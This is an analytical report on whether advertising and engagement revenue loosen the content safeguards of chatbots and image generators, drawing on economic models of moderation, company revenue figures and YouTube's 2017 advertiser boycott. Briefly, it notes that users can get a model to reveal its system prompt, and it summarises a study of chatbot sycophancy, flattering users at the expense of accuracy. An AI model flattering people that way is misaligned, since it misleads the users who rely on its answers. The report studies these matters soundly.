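# How Advertising and Engagement Revenue Affect the Content Safeguards of Generative AI

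## What ad-funded generative systems are and where their safeguards sit

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most people use them as chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or as features of a service they already use, such as the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram. These systems cost a lot to run, and most of their users pay nothing. Companies fund them through subscriptions, fees from businesses, investors' money and, increasingly, advertising. An AI product is an *ad-funded deployment* when advertisers pay for all or part of its use. A *content safeguard* is any measure a company takes to restrict what its system will say, show or do, such as training a chatbot to refuse to give instructions for building a weapon, or blocking sexual images of real people.

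Safeguards can limit growth. For example, a company's image generator might refuse to make sexualised pictures, while its product team calculates that a more permissive version would attract several million people, nearly all of whom would use it for free. A company that sells ads could earn something from those people immediately, whereas for one that relies on subscriptions they would mostly be a cost until some of them upgraded. The permissive version would also risk lawsuits, action by regulators, the loss of advertisers who don't want their brands near such pictures, and harm to the people in them. The dispute is about whether advertising money leads companies to choose the permissive version in cases like this, and whether it does so often enough to be a pattern.

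Critics raised concerns as soon as OpenAI announced, in January 2026, that ChatGPT would carry ads. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the information systems lecturer Raffaele Ciriello asked whether the company's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) argues that if a company trains a model to bring in ad revenue, users have no way of knowing whether accuracy still comes before profit. Both pieces were written before ChatGPT had shown any ads, and they argue from the record of social media.

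### How an answer earns money

The finances of a chatbot with ads come down, roughly, to

$$\text{margin} \approx N \times q \times (a \times p - c)$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $q$ the number of queries each one makes, $a$ the number of ads per query, $p$ the price the company gets per ad, and $c$ the computing cost of a query. The bracket is what one query earns after its own cost.

Chatbots differ from social media in that last term. A social network shows posts that other people wrote, so showing one more costs it almost nothing, and more use nearly always means more profit. A chatbot has to compute every answer. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot that shows one ad for every ten answers and earns 2 cents per ad brings in 0.2 cents per answer. If each answer costs 0.1 cents to compute, the company profits most from its heaviest users. If each costs 0.3 cents, it loses the most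 money on them. Advertising therefore doesn't always give a chatbot company a reason to want more use.

The economics differ again for an *integrated generative tool*, a chatbot or image generator built into a larger service. Even if its answers carry no ads and lose money by themselves, they can still be profitable overall if they keep people in a feed that does carry ads.

Ad revenue also depends on price. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) explains that digital advertisers pay per view or per click, at prices set by auction. Users who seem likely to buy cost more to reach. OpenAI added per-click bidding to ChatGPT during 2026, and by the end of August most campaigns were priced by clicks or by outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Under this kind of pricing, an hour of idle conversation may earn less than one question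 about running shoes. Long sessions still help the company indirectly, because they create more openings for ads and past chats help it choose which ad to show.

When the chatbot refuses a request, the user may leave for a rival that complies, which lowers $N$, or stay and ask for less, which lowers $q$. A refusal can also remove a place for an ad. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. If ChatGPT refuses to generate the image, there is no wait during which to show one.

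Many of the subjects where safeguards matter most carry no ads, though. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) rules out ads near health, mental health and politics, and in accounts that the company predicts belong to minors. Declining to discuss a drug overdose therefore costs OpenAI no ad revenue at that moment, though it could reduce later revenue if the user visits less often. A two-sentence refusal also costs less to compute than a video, and stricter rules may raise $p$ if brands will pay more to appear in a product they consider safe. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether a refusal costs money.

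### The layers of safeguard

A company can restrict its system at several points between a request and a reply, and it can relax any one of these restrictions without changing the others.

The deepest layer is training. Developers give a model examples of good replies, including refusals, and then reward the answers that human or automated graders prefer. They can loosen this safeguard by including fewer refusals or by telling graders to penalize unhelpful answers more. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, discussing paid influence, says that users cannot check whether a company has nudged answers towards a product unless they have the training data or the details of fine-tuning. Changes to refusals are hard to check for the same reason. Outsiders see only that the model behaves differently, and often can't tell whether anyone intended the change.

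After training, a company can add safeguards through the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. An engineer can delete a sentence from it in minutes without retraining the model. The public finds out about the change if the company publishes its prompts or a user gets the model to repeat them.

Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model and outputs before they reach the user. A filter typically scores each item for a category such as sexual content and blocks anything above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 lets more through without changing any published rule. Of the ways to loosen safeguards, this may be the easiest to hide and also the easiest to defend, since a strict filter also blocks many harmless requests.

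Access limits determine who can use a feature. A company can weaken an age limit by accepting whatever birth date a user types in. Payment limits are harder to interpret. Putting a risky image tool behind a subscription works as a safeguard because fewer people can misuse it and each of them is tied to a payment card, but it also makes the tool a reason to subscribe.

Safeguards also depend on the staff who review reports, ban accounts and look for new kinds of abuse. If a company cuts their budget, the rules stay the same but enforcement slows. The published policy is the most visible safeguard but the least reliable guide to the others, because a company can keep a strict policy while relaxing the rest.

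Companies sometimes loosen safeguards openly. Elon Musk's company xAI offers looser limits as a selling point of its chatbot Grok, which has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* describes the "Spicy" mode as a way to generate sexual images and videos and the "Unhinged" mode as a combative personality. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, listed both modes as risks in its stock-market filing, warning investors that they could bring regulatory and reputational trouble. SpaceX wrote that the modes "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings," as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

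Evidence about safeguards comes mostly from what outsiders can see. Researchers can compare published policies, or send the same prompts to several chatbots and count the refusals. They usually need leaked documents, court records or former employees to learn why a cut-off moved or a team shrank.

### Who pays for what in late 2026

| Product | Form | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Stand-alone chatbot | Advertisers; Go users also pay a small fee; other OpenAI income covers the gap |
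| ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education | Stand-alone chatbot | Subscribers and organisations |
| Meta AI | Mostly built into Meta's apps | Meta's advertising business |
| Google's AI search products | Built into the search engine | Google's advertising business |
| Grok | Built into X, and also stand-alone | Advertisers on X, subscribers, and the rest of SpaceX |
| Claude | Stand-alone chatbot | Subscribers and businesses |

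ChatGPT separates tiers with ads from tiers without them most clearly. Ads began in the United States on February 9, 2026, only for adults on the Free and Go tiers, and OpenAI kept that division when it extended ads to 31 more countries in August (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). Users on the Free tier can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. At the end of August it was running at $1 billion a year. With more than 1 billion weekly users, that is about a dollar per user, including those on Plus and other tiers without ads. Before the ads began, the trade site Search Engine Land cited a reported total revenue of $20 billion a year. On those figures, ads bring in at most 5% of revenue, and less if other revenue has grown since. "Ad-funded" is accurate for the free tier, but subscribers and business customers supply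 most of the money behind it.

Targeted advertising became the dominant source of revenue for both Google and Facebook long before either had a chatbot, according to the University of Sydney article. Both companies have since added generative tools to services already funded by ads. Google's tools write summaries above its search results. Meta AI answers questions inside the company's social apps, and Meta also uses those conversations to choose the ads people see elsewhere. Both companies can judge a generative tool by its effect on the whole service, so they may consider it a success even if it earns nothing directly.

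Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models. Even without advertisers, it has an interest in frequent use, because people tend to cancel subscriptions they no longer use.

Grok is harder to classify. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, along with the social network X (formerly Twitter). *S-1/A#2*, the prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, reports about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X in March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. According to *Financial Review* (2026), an unofficial compilation of SpaceX's figures, the unit that holds X and xAI earned $1,844 million from advertising in 2025 and $1,357 million from everything else. Advertising made up 58% of the unit's revenue that year, down from 78% in 2023.

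Subscriptions are part of the other 42%. Social Media Today found about 6.3 million paying subscribers in the filing, 4.4 million for X's premium plans and 1.9 million for Grok's, and reported that subscription revenue rose by $365 million during 2025. Total subscription revenue was therefore at least $365 million, which means subscriptions made up between 11% and 42% of the unit's revenue that year.

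The revenue mix has changed a lot since then. The unit's revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reported that revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, thanks to leases of computing power, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, and Grok. If X's ads still bring in about $460 million a quarter, as they did in 2025, they now supply roughly 6% of the unit's revenue. But the relevant mix for judging any one decision is the one at the time. When Grok's image tool caused a scandal at the turn of 2026, advertising had supplied more than half of the unit's revenue over the preceding year.

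### Three explanations for looser safeguards

Suppose a company with ads does relax its limits. There are at least three possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The *advertising hypothesis* holds that money from advertisers is itself the cause. If so, safeguards should loosen after a company introduces ads, or be looser in its ad-funded products than in comparable paid ones. They should also follow advertisers' wishes and become stricter wherever brands object.

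The *engagement hypothesis* is that safeguards come under pressure because of what a company measures. Engagement means recorded use, such as time spent, clicks, replies, messages and return visits. If managers reward staff for raising those numbers, or developers train a model on them, there will be pressure to weaken limits that end conversations. The same could happen in a companion app funded by subscriptions instead of advertising.

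The *growth hypothesis* is that companies loosen safeguards to compete for users and investors. A company that is behind its rivals, or spending its cash quickly, may offer what the others refuse in order to catch up. If the hypothesis is right, safeguards should loosen mostly among challengers and around product launches, whatever the source of revenue.

In practice the three overlap. An ad-funded company's revenue depends partly on how much each person uses the product, so the company has a standing reason to set engagement goals, and much of any advertising effect may work through those goals. Companies don't clearly separate advertising from engagement in their own statements. OpenAI has said it will not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. SpaceX told investors that it manages its AI business for revenue and profit "rather than with the primary objective of growing or maintaining MAU levels"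 (monthly active users), yet Social Media Today quotes the same filing as planning to raise X's revenue by "increasing engagement".

Internal documents projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to a report cited by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Losses like these give a company reason to sell ads and to loosen limits that put users off, so it could do both in the same year without one causing the other.

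Showing that advertising *systematically* loosens safeguards would take a difference that recurs across several companies, or within one company before and after ads arrive, on the same test of what the system will produce. A few bad episodes at ad-funded companies are not enough. The difference should grow with dependence on ads, and it should persist when ad-funded companies are compared with rivals that have similar users, legal exposure and pressure to grow, but no advertisers. Comparing ChatGPT's tiers with and without ads would keep the company constant, but it helps only if OpenAI sets different limits for free and paying users. Across companies the sample is tiny, perhaps half a dozen large firms, and one of them describes its social network to investors as a "free speech platform". A single owner's convictions could account for most of any gap between the ad-funded group and the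 rest.

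## Economic models of how strict a platform chooses to be

Whether a refusal costs an ad-funded company money depends on how users and advertisers respond to stricter rules. Economists have modeled these responses for social media, where moderation means removing users' posts. In their models, a platform that sells ads has more reason to moderate than one that sells subscriptions under some conditions.

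### Moderating to gain users

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compared a platform funded by advertising with one funded by subscriptions. They considered material that almost everyone dislikes to some degree, such as threats, graphic violence and hate speech, and left out partisan politics. In their model, each user has a position $x$ between 0 and 1 that measures how extreme the user's posts are, and users are spread evenly across that range.

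The platform picks a moderation threshold $y$ and removes every post more extreme than that. People above the threshold can't post, so they leave. Everyone else gets something from posting and something from reading. Posting is worth $\alpha x$, so the most extreme users enjoy it most. Reading is worth $v$, minus a penalty for each post more extreme than the reader's own. The penalty for a post equals its extremeness, so a user at $x$ who sees everything up to $y$ has a total utility of

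$$U(x) = \alpha x + v - \int_x^y t\,dt = \alpha x + v - \frac{y^2 - x^2}{2}$$

A user joins if this is at least zero. Utility rises with $x$, because extreme users get more out of posting and find less to object to. The membership therefore runs from some mildest member, $x_A$, up to the threshold. Setting $U(x_A) = 0$ gives

$$x_A(y) = -\alpha + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + y^2 - 2v}$$

as long as $y$ is at least $\sqrt{2v}$. Below that point even the mildest person on the scale joins, and $x_A$ is zero.

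Advertisers pay a fixed amount per user, so the ad platform maximizes its user base, $y - x_A$. If it lowers the threshold $y$ slightly, it loses a few extreme users and gains some milder ones. It gains $y/\sqrt{y^2 + \alpha^2 - 2v}$ users for each one it loses, which is more than one exactly when $\alpha < \sqrt{2v}$. In that case, the platform tightens until the threshold reaches $y = \sqrt{2v}$, where even the mildest person has joined and further removals would only lose users. If $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{2v}$ or more, tightening never increases revenue, so the platform removes nothing.

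A subscription platform also sets a price $p$, and people join only if $U(x)$ is at least $p$. Suppose it moderates enough to win over the mildest person, whose utility is $v - y^2/2$. The threshold $y$ must then be $\sqrt{2(v-p)}$, and revenue is $p\sqrt{2(v-p)}$. Revenue peaks at $p = 2v/3$, where the threshold is $\sqrt{2v/3}$. The platform could instead leave everything up and charge a different price to the extreme users who remain. It picks whichever option earns more.

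Take $v = 0.18$ as an example. The formulas give the following results, with each platform's better option marked by an asterisk.

| | Ad platform: share of users | Subscription platform: share of users, price, revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.1$, no moderation | 29% | 14%, 0.135, 0.019 |
| $\alpha = 0.1$, best threshold | 60% (threshold 0.60)* | 35%, 0.12, 0.042 (threshold 0.35)* |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, no moderation | 56% | 26%, 0.32, 0.084* |
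| $\alpha = 0.5$, best threshold | 60% (threshold 0.60)* | 35%, 0.12, 0.042 (threshold 0.35) |

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, people care little about posting. Without moderation, the ad platform attracts only the most extreme 29% of people, because everyone milder finds it unpleasant. Removing posts from the top 40% of the scale drives away everyone with a position above 0.60 and brings in everyone else, which doubles the audience. The subscription platform also moderates in this case.

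When $\alpha$ is 0.5, extreme users value posting a great deal, and the subscription platform can charge them for it. It earns twice as much by leaving all content up and charging the most extreme 26% of users 0.32 as it would by moderating and charging 0.12. The ad platform earns no more from its keenest users than from any other viewer, so it moderates to raise its audience from 56% to 60%. At this value of $v$, the subscription platform stops moderating once $\alpha$ passes about 0.26, while the ad platform stops only at 0.60.

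Advertising therefore makes a platform more likely to moderate, but less strict when it does. An ad-funded platform can stop removing content once the mildest person is willing to join for free. A subscription platform has to remove more, because it must make the service pleasant enough for the same person to pay.

Liu and colleagues also calculated the threshold that maximises users' total utility. For $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 0.48, so the ad platform is too lax and the subscription platform too strict. This order holds whenever both platforms would moderate and some moderation is also best for users as a whole. The ad platform keeps some people whose posts reduce other users' utility by more than the posters gain, because those people still see ads. At $\alpha = 0.5$, users as a whole would be better off without moderation, but the ad platform still moderates.

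These results depend heavily on what annoys readers. When Liu and colleagues assumed that readers mind only how far a post is from their own position, not how extreme it is, no platform moderated, because removing the worst posts no longer brought in enough mild users. The main results still hold if advertisers pay less on a more extreme platform, but only if the discount is small. Liu and colleagues found some support in the written policies of 103 platforms, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

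### Why an ad platform might keep a leaky filter

Liu and colleagues extended the model to a filter that, like real ones, misses some banned posts and wrongly removes some permitted ones. A user's utility falls by $c$ when they lose a post. They concluded that a subscription platform always gains from a more accurate filter, but that an ad platform may prefer an inaccurate one even if the better version is free.

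In the paper's example, $v = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $c = 0.3$. With a perfect filter, the ad platform can attract at most 71% of users. With a filter that catches 88% of banned posts and wrongly removes 12% of permitted ones, the model's formulas imply that it can keep about three-quarters of users, made up of the mildest 68% and the most extreme 7%. The extreme users put up with constant removals because a few of their posts get through and little on the platform bothers them. Mild users see slightly more unpleasant material, but the platform keeps most of them by tightening its threshold a little.

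The ad platform's preference for a less accurate filter has limits. If the filter gets much worse, mild users leave faster than extreme ones arrive. If people mind a lot about losing posts ($c$ is large), the ad platform wants accuracy too. Parts of the argument rest on extensive numerical checks rather than a full proof. Still, it gives some reason to doubt an ad-funded company that blames weak enforcement on the limits of its technology.

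### When advertisers care what their ads appear beside

Up to this point advertisers have paid for users and ignored the content. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, gave them a stake in it. Their platform hosts safe material and "unsafe" material, meaning content that is not plainly illegal but that could embarrass a brand. The platform chooses how strictly to moderate, $m$, from 0 to 1. The amount of unsafe content left is $\theta(m)$, which falls from 1 with no moderation to 0 with full moderation. The three parties' payoffs are:

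$$\text{platform profit} = pa - C(m)$$

$$\text{user utility} = u + \phi\,\theta(m) - \gamma a$$

$$\text{advertiser utility} = rn - \lambda\,\theta(m) - p$$

Here $a$ is the number of advertisers, each running one ad, $p$ is the price of an ad and $C(m)$ is the cost of moderating. Users get $u$ from safe content and lose $\gamma$ for each ad. Advertisers earn $r$ for each of the $n$ users they reach, and $\lambda$ is the damage to a brand from unsafe content.

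The remaining term, $\phi$, is users' taste for unsafe content. If $\phi$ is positive, users like content that advertisers want removed, so the two groups have *conflicting* preferences. If $\phi$ is negative, users also want it removed, and the preferences are *congruent*.

Stricter moderation changes advertisers' demand in two ways. The *brand-safety effect* is the gain in demand from removing content that brands don't want to appear beside. The *eyeball effect* is the change in the number of users, which alters what an ad is worth. In the simplest version of the model, where unsafe content falls in proportion to strictness, the combined result at a given ad price is

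$$\frac{da}{dm} = \frac{\lambda - r\phi}{1 + \gamma r}$$

The $\lambda$ term is the brand-safety effect, and the $-r\phi$ term is the eyeball effect. The denominator shrinks both because more advertisers bring more ads, which drive some users away.

With congruent preferences, both effects favour stricter rules. With conflicting preferences, they oppose each other, and the platform doesn't moderate at all if $\lambda$ is no larger than $r\phi$. For example, if $r$ is 0.9 and $\phi$ is 0.05, unsafe content draws in another 5% of potential users before any change in the number of ads. Those users are worth $r\phi = 0.045$ to each advertiser. If the damage to a brand is less than that, both the advertiser and the platform are better off with the unsafe content and the larger audience.

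It would be natural to expect that the more brands worry, the stricter the platform becomes. That is true only if moderation is cheap. Madio and Quinn use a cost of $cm^2/2$ and illustrate the model with $u = r = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.05$. Their formula then gives these levels of strictness:

| Damage to brands ($\lambda$) | Cheap moderation ($c = 0.2$) | Expensive moderation ($c = 0.5$) |
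|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 5% |

When moderation is expensive, the platform first becomes stricter and then less strict as brands grow more nervous. It has to cut its ad price to keep them, so each advertiser brings in less money and moderation no longer pays for itself. This may be one reason why advertiser boycotts don't always lead to stricter rules.

A platform that responds to advertisers can also be too strict. Madio and Quinn found that when users hardly care about unsafe content but it would badly harm brands, such a platform removes more content than would be best for the platform, advertisers and users combined.

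The direction of advertising's influence therefore depends largely on $\phi$, and experiments on social media give conflicting evidence about its sign. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen people for six weeks. They spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads, which suggests that $\phi$ is positive. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter, which made their removal more likely. The users who posted the tweets were as active as before, but the people they had attacked became more active. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) reports an increase of 13 minutes a week, or 13%, for the targets of hateful replies.

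Both findings can be true, since onlookers may be drawn to a fight that its target wants to escape. Madio and Quinn assume that all users have the same taste, and expect that if tastes were mixed, the platform would follow the larger group. Onlookers usually outnumber targets, so the conflicting case may be more common on social networks.

### How competition loosens the rules

Madio and Quinn also model competition between two identical platforms. Each user joins one of them, while advertisers can buy space on both. Competition is fiercer when users are less loyal to their platform.

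Fiercer competition for users makes both platforms *less* strict whenever

$$\phi > -\frac{\lambda\gamma}{2}$$

When users like unsafe content, competition loosens the rules because a platform that removes the content loses users to its rival. Competition can also loosen the rules when users mildly dislike the content, because stricter rules attract advertisers and the extra ads annoy users, who can now switch to the rival. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, competition makes platforms stricter only if users dislike the content enough that $\phi$ is below $-0.05$. Otherwise, it loosens the rules.

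In this model, a company that loosens its rules to stop users leaving for a rival is behaving as the growth hypothesis predicts, but it wants those users because advertisers pay for them. An outsider who saw only the rule change therefore couldn't tell whether the advertising or the growth hypothesis explained it.

### What changes when the company makes the content

A chatbot company produces its content itself, through its model. Madio and Quinn briefly discuss a similar business, an ad-funded news outlet that decides how provocative to make its own articles. Tamer, more professional work costs more to produce and is safer for advertisers, while sensational work may attract more readers. The two effects also apply fairly well to that case.

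The model by Liu and colleagues applies poorly to chatbots. In their equation, the only reason to moderate is that people dislike reading other users' extreme posts, but most chats are private. If we remove the reading penalty and let $\alpha x$ stand for the pleasure of getting an extreme request fulfilled, utility becomes $\alpha x + v$, which is positive for everybody. A chatbot with no rules then attracts all potential users, while a threshold of 0.60 turns away 40% of them. A subscription chatbot has no reason to refuse extreme requests either, so the difference between the two revenue models disappears.

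That is too bleak as a prediction, because a chatbot can offend people with something they never asked for, and many would avoid a product known for producing abuse. Extreme outputs can also put off other readers when they are public, as Grok's replies to posts on X are. But in private use, one user's extreme request doesn't spoil the service for others, so much of the pressure to be strict has to come from advertisers, the law, the company's own values or its reputation.

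Pressure from advertisers may also be weaker in private chats. Madio and Quinn consider two kinds of damage to brands. The first grows with the number of users who see an ad beside unsafe content. In a private chat, only the person who asked for the content sees the ad, and that person is unlikely to blame the brand. The second comes from a scandal and doesn't depend on the size of the audience. A private chat could still cause such a scandal, since a single screenshot can reach the press.

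In the model, the platform can make advertisers safer only by removing content. A chatbot company can also answer the request and leave out the ad, as OpenAI does with health and politics, which lowers $\lambda$ without making the chatbot stricter. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the choice of whether to show an ad on each query. The best policy is to show one only if its immediate revenue exceeds the long-run value of an ad-free answer, which comes from users who stay or subscribe. Competition shifts that policy towards ad-free answers. Companies may therefore compete for users by showing fewer ads, which leaves less need to compete by loosening rules.

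Computing costs don't change the best threshold in Liu and colleagues' model, as long as each user brings in more ad revenue than their answers cost. If users lose the company money, it has no immediate reason to loosen its safeguards, although it may do so in the hope of earning more later. Madio and Quinn assume that moderation costs don't depend on how much content there is, but a chatbot's filter runs on every request, which adds to the cost, though refusals save some computing.

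There is little direct evidence on what chatbot users want from looser behaviour. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested one kind, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Participants used a chatbot without knowing its model or instructions, then chose whether to keep it or switch for a later task. If anything, they liked the more sycophantic version less than the ordinary one. According to the paper, people may still like some flattery, and companies may already have set the amount close to what users prefer. If so, a company would gain no users by adding more. But flattery is a poor guide to demand for sexual images or violent stories, because the people who want such material may want it strongly.

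Both moderation models also leave out anyone who is neither a user nor an advertiser. Even the "best" threshold in Liu and colleagues' paper is based only on the platform's users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, because companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms fall on third parties. Its example is fake intimate imagery, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. A victim on a social network might be a member who could leave, but the person in a fake nude may never have used the image generator, so the company wouldn't lose them as a customer.

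### Models of AI companies themselves

Three papers from autumn 2026 come closer to the economics of AI products, although none of them combines advertising with a choice of safeguards.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to its language model to competing businesses. A travel agency, for instance, might use the model in a customer-service chatbot that could give bad legal advice about cancellations. The agency pays for such accidents, and the developer bears none of the damage directly. Businesses value safer models more, so the developer can charge them higher fees, but bargaining leaves it with only part of that gain. It may therefore invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits.

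In this model, a company can underinvest in safety even without advertisers. But the result concerns fairly ordinary errors rather than catastrophes, and Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful. That assumption leaves out the main difficulty with refusals, which is that some customers want what the safeguard blocks.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models how a company that can sell both ads and subscriptions sets the quality of each chatbot tier. "Quality" here means capability: a stronger model, more computing effort per answer or a higher usage limit. Higher quality costs more to provide. Ads make answers less useful, because people trust the answers less or hold back personal details, but better answers make the ads more valuable. A single company designs all the plans, knowing that users will pick whichever suits them.

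The main result is that ads improve the plans at the bottom of the menu and worsen those in the middle. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, in which a full load of ads reduces an answer's usefulness by 60%. It compares a company that sells only subscriptions with one that also sells ads, for three users ranked by how much they value quality.

| User's rank | Ads shown, as share of maximum | Quality supplied | Price paid | Net benefit to user |
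|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | 100% | 0 → 0.12 | 0 → 0.02 | 0 → 0.004 |
| 75th percentile | 71% | 0.50 → 0.43 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.063 → 0.043 |
| 90th percentile | none | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.12 |

With ads, the user at the 40th percentile gets some useful service, whereas a subscription-only company would provide none. The user in the middle pays less, but the drop in service quality outweighs the saving. The user near the top sees no ads and gets the same service, but pays about 7% more. The company can raise its top price because ads make the middle plans worse, which gives premium users less reason to switch to them.

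In another of the paper's examples, capping ads at 78% of the maximum gives consumers a total benefit of 0.049, compared with 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.032 with no limit. A moderate cap makes the cheaper plans more useful while leaving enough ad revenue to pay for them. Cheaper computing can both raise quality and reduce the number of ads. Total ad revenue may still grow, because better answers make the remaining ads worth more.

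Whether ads lead to better quality depends on that last link. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) studies streaming services, news sites and social networks that sell access and show ads. It finds that more profitable advertising makes these platforms invest less in content quality. As ads become more lucrative, a platform opens more of its content to people who pay little, and improving that content makes the cheap plan more tempting to those who would otherwise pay more. In the chatbot model, better answers also earn more per ad, which can outweigh this effect for users who pay the least.

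Ji and colleagues model capability, and their results don't apply directly to safeguards, since a company can offer a weak model with strict rules or a strong one with hardly any. But their reasoning about tiers suggests a possibility that the moderation models leave out. If some users will pay for fewer restrictions, a company has a reason to keep its free, ad-supported tier strict and sell a looser version to subscribers. The loosest rules would then apply in the tier without ads, the opposite of what the advertising hypothesis predicts.

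## Why advertisers sometimes push for stricter content rules

Advertisers worried about their brands can sometimes keep buying ads on a platform and ask only that their ads be kept away from certain content, rather than that the platform remove it. The clearest case of advertisers making a platform tighten its rules was YouTube in 2017, after this kind of protection had publicly failed.

### How brands keep their ads away from content

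The advertising industry distinguishes brand safety from brand suitability. Brand safety covers material that no mainstream advertiser wants to fund, such as terrorist propaganda. Brand suitability covers lawful but sensitive material, where each advertiser sets its own limits. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining brand suitability* that a toy maker and a video game publisher may disagree about the same page.

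Automated auctions for ad space close in milliseconds, which leaves no time to read the page. Firms such as Integral Ad Science (IAS) and DoubleVerify therefore crawl pages, apps and videos in advance and rate each one by category and usually by risk level. The buyer's software looks up the rating and declines to bid if the page falls outside the brand's limits. After the advertiser buys the space, the rating firm's code can check the content around the ad, then block the ad or report the problem. According to Rijo's *Explaining brand safety* (2026), uncrawled pages have no rating, so some software lets buyers avoid them.

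Early tools looked for blocked keywords in a page's address and text. Newer ones also analyse images, sound and tone. Many use categories from the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019. GARM's 2020 framework listed 11 sensitive categories. In each, it marked some content as unfit for any advertising and sorted the rest into three levels of risk. Gratuitous depictions were high risk, breaking news was medium and educational treatment was low. An airline could use these levels to avoid footage of a plane crash but accept a feature on aviation safety.

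These tools can influence what people make without taking anything down. *Advertising as governance* (Joseph and Bishop, 2024) describes how YouTube pays creators per thousand views, at a rate that changes with demand from advertisers. Creators can therefore see in dollars how much advertisers value their audience.

### The YouTube boycott

In early 2017, The Times of London reported that ads from large brands were running beside extremist videos on YouTube. More than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, by the newspaper's count. Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa apologised on March 20. The next day, Google announced stricter content policies, safer default settings for advertisers and exclusions that a brand could apply to its whole account.

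From February 2018, channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers or 4,000 hours of viewing could also no longer earn money from YouTube, and larger channels that repeatedly broke its rules risked losing their ads. *YouTube "Adpocalypse"* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023) reports that the programme that pays creators previously had almost no restrictions. YouTube's chief executive had said the previous December that the company wanted advertisers "to have peace of mind". The boycott almost certainly caused these changes, but they mostly affected which videos could earn money, and a video without ads could stay online.

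Andres and colleagues studied where creators put their effort afterwards. Many YouTubers also use Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a monthly fee for extra material. In the paper's model, a creator has a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two. Each unit of effort on YouTube earns $r$. On Patreon the first unit earns $\rho$ and each further unit earns less, because the creator sells the most profitable extras first. The creator keeps adding work on Patreon until the next unit would earn no more there than on YouTube, which gives

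$$e_P = \rho - r$$

as long as the creator has that much effort to give. For example, take a creator with 8 units of effort and a $\rho$ of 10. If YouTube pays 7 per unit, the creator spends 3 units on Patreon and 5 on YouTube. If new rules cut YouTube's pay to 5, the split reverses.

The model assumes that creators face no penalty for toxic material on Patreon, so they make their posts there as toxic as they and their fans like. If YouTube pays creators less, the total amount of toxic material on Patreon should therefore increase, but the average post there should not become more toxic.

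To test this, Andres and colleagues followed about 11,000 video creators on Patreon from August 2017 to August 2018. About 85% had linked to a YouTube channel. The researchers compared how this group's activity changed after December 2017 with how the rest's did. The YouTube group posted more material for paying subscribers and gained more of them, while its free posts stayed at the same level. Total toxicity rose but average toxicity did not, as the model predicts.

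The toxicity finding is fairly weak evidence because the researchers could score only the titles of posts, and only for creators whose pages still existed in 2022. YouTube's new threshold also cut off small channels regardless of what they made, so the study mostly shows how creators respond when ad income falls, rather than how they respond when a platform punishes offensive videos.

Tubefilter (2022) describes a risqué channel that often lost its ads on YouTube but made between $900 and $4,000 a month on Patreon. This lends some support to the idea that products users pay for may end up with the loosest rules.

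### Lawful content that lost its ads

The boycott also hurt creators whose videos few people would call harmful. The Great War, a channel about the First World War, had published nearly 500 educational videos. The Daily Dot reported that YouTube flagged 75% of them for manual review because they dealt with war. A producer said Patreon was the main reason the show could continue.

Classifiers can also be inconsistent. PPC Land's *YouTube's demonetization system silences journalism while fraud thrives* reports on a creator named Boyle, who compared notes with the owner of a larger channel that had covered the Jeffrey Epstein case in several videos without losing ads. That owner bleeped out sensitive words and avoided profanity.

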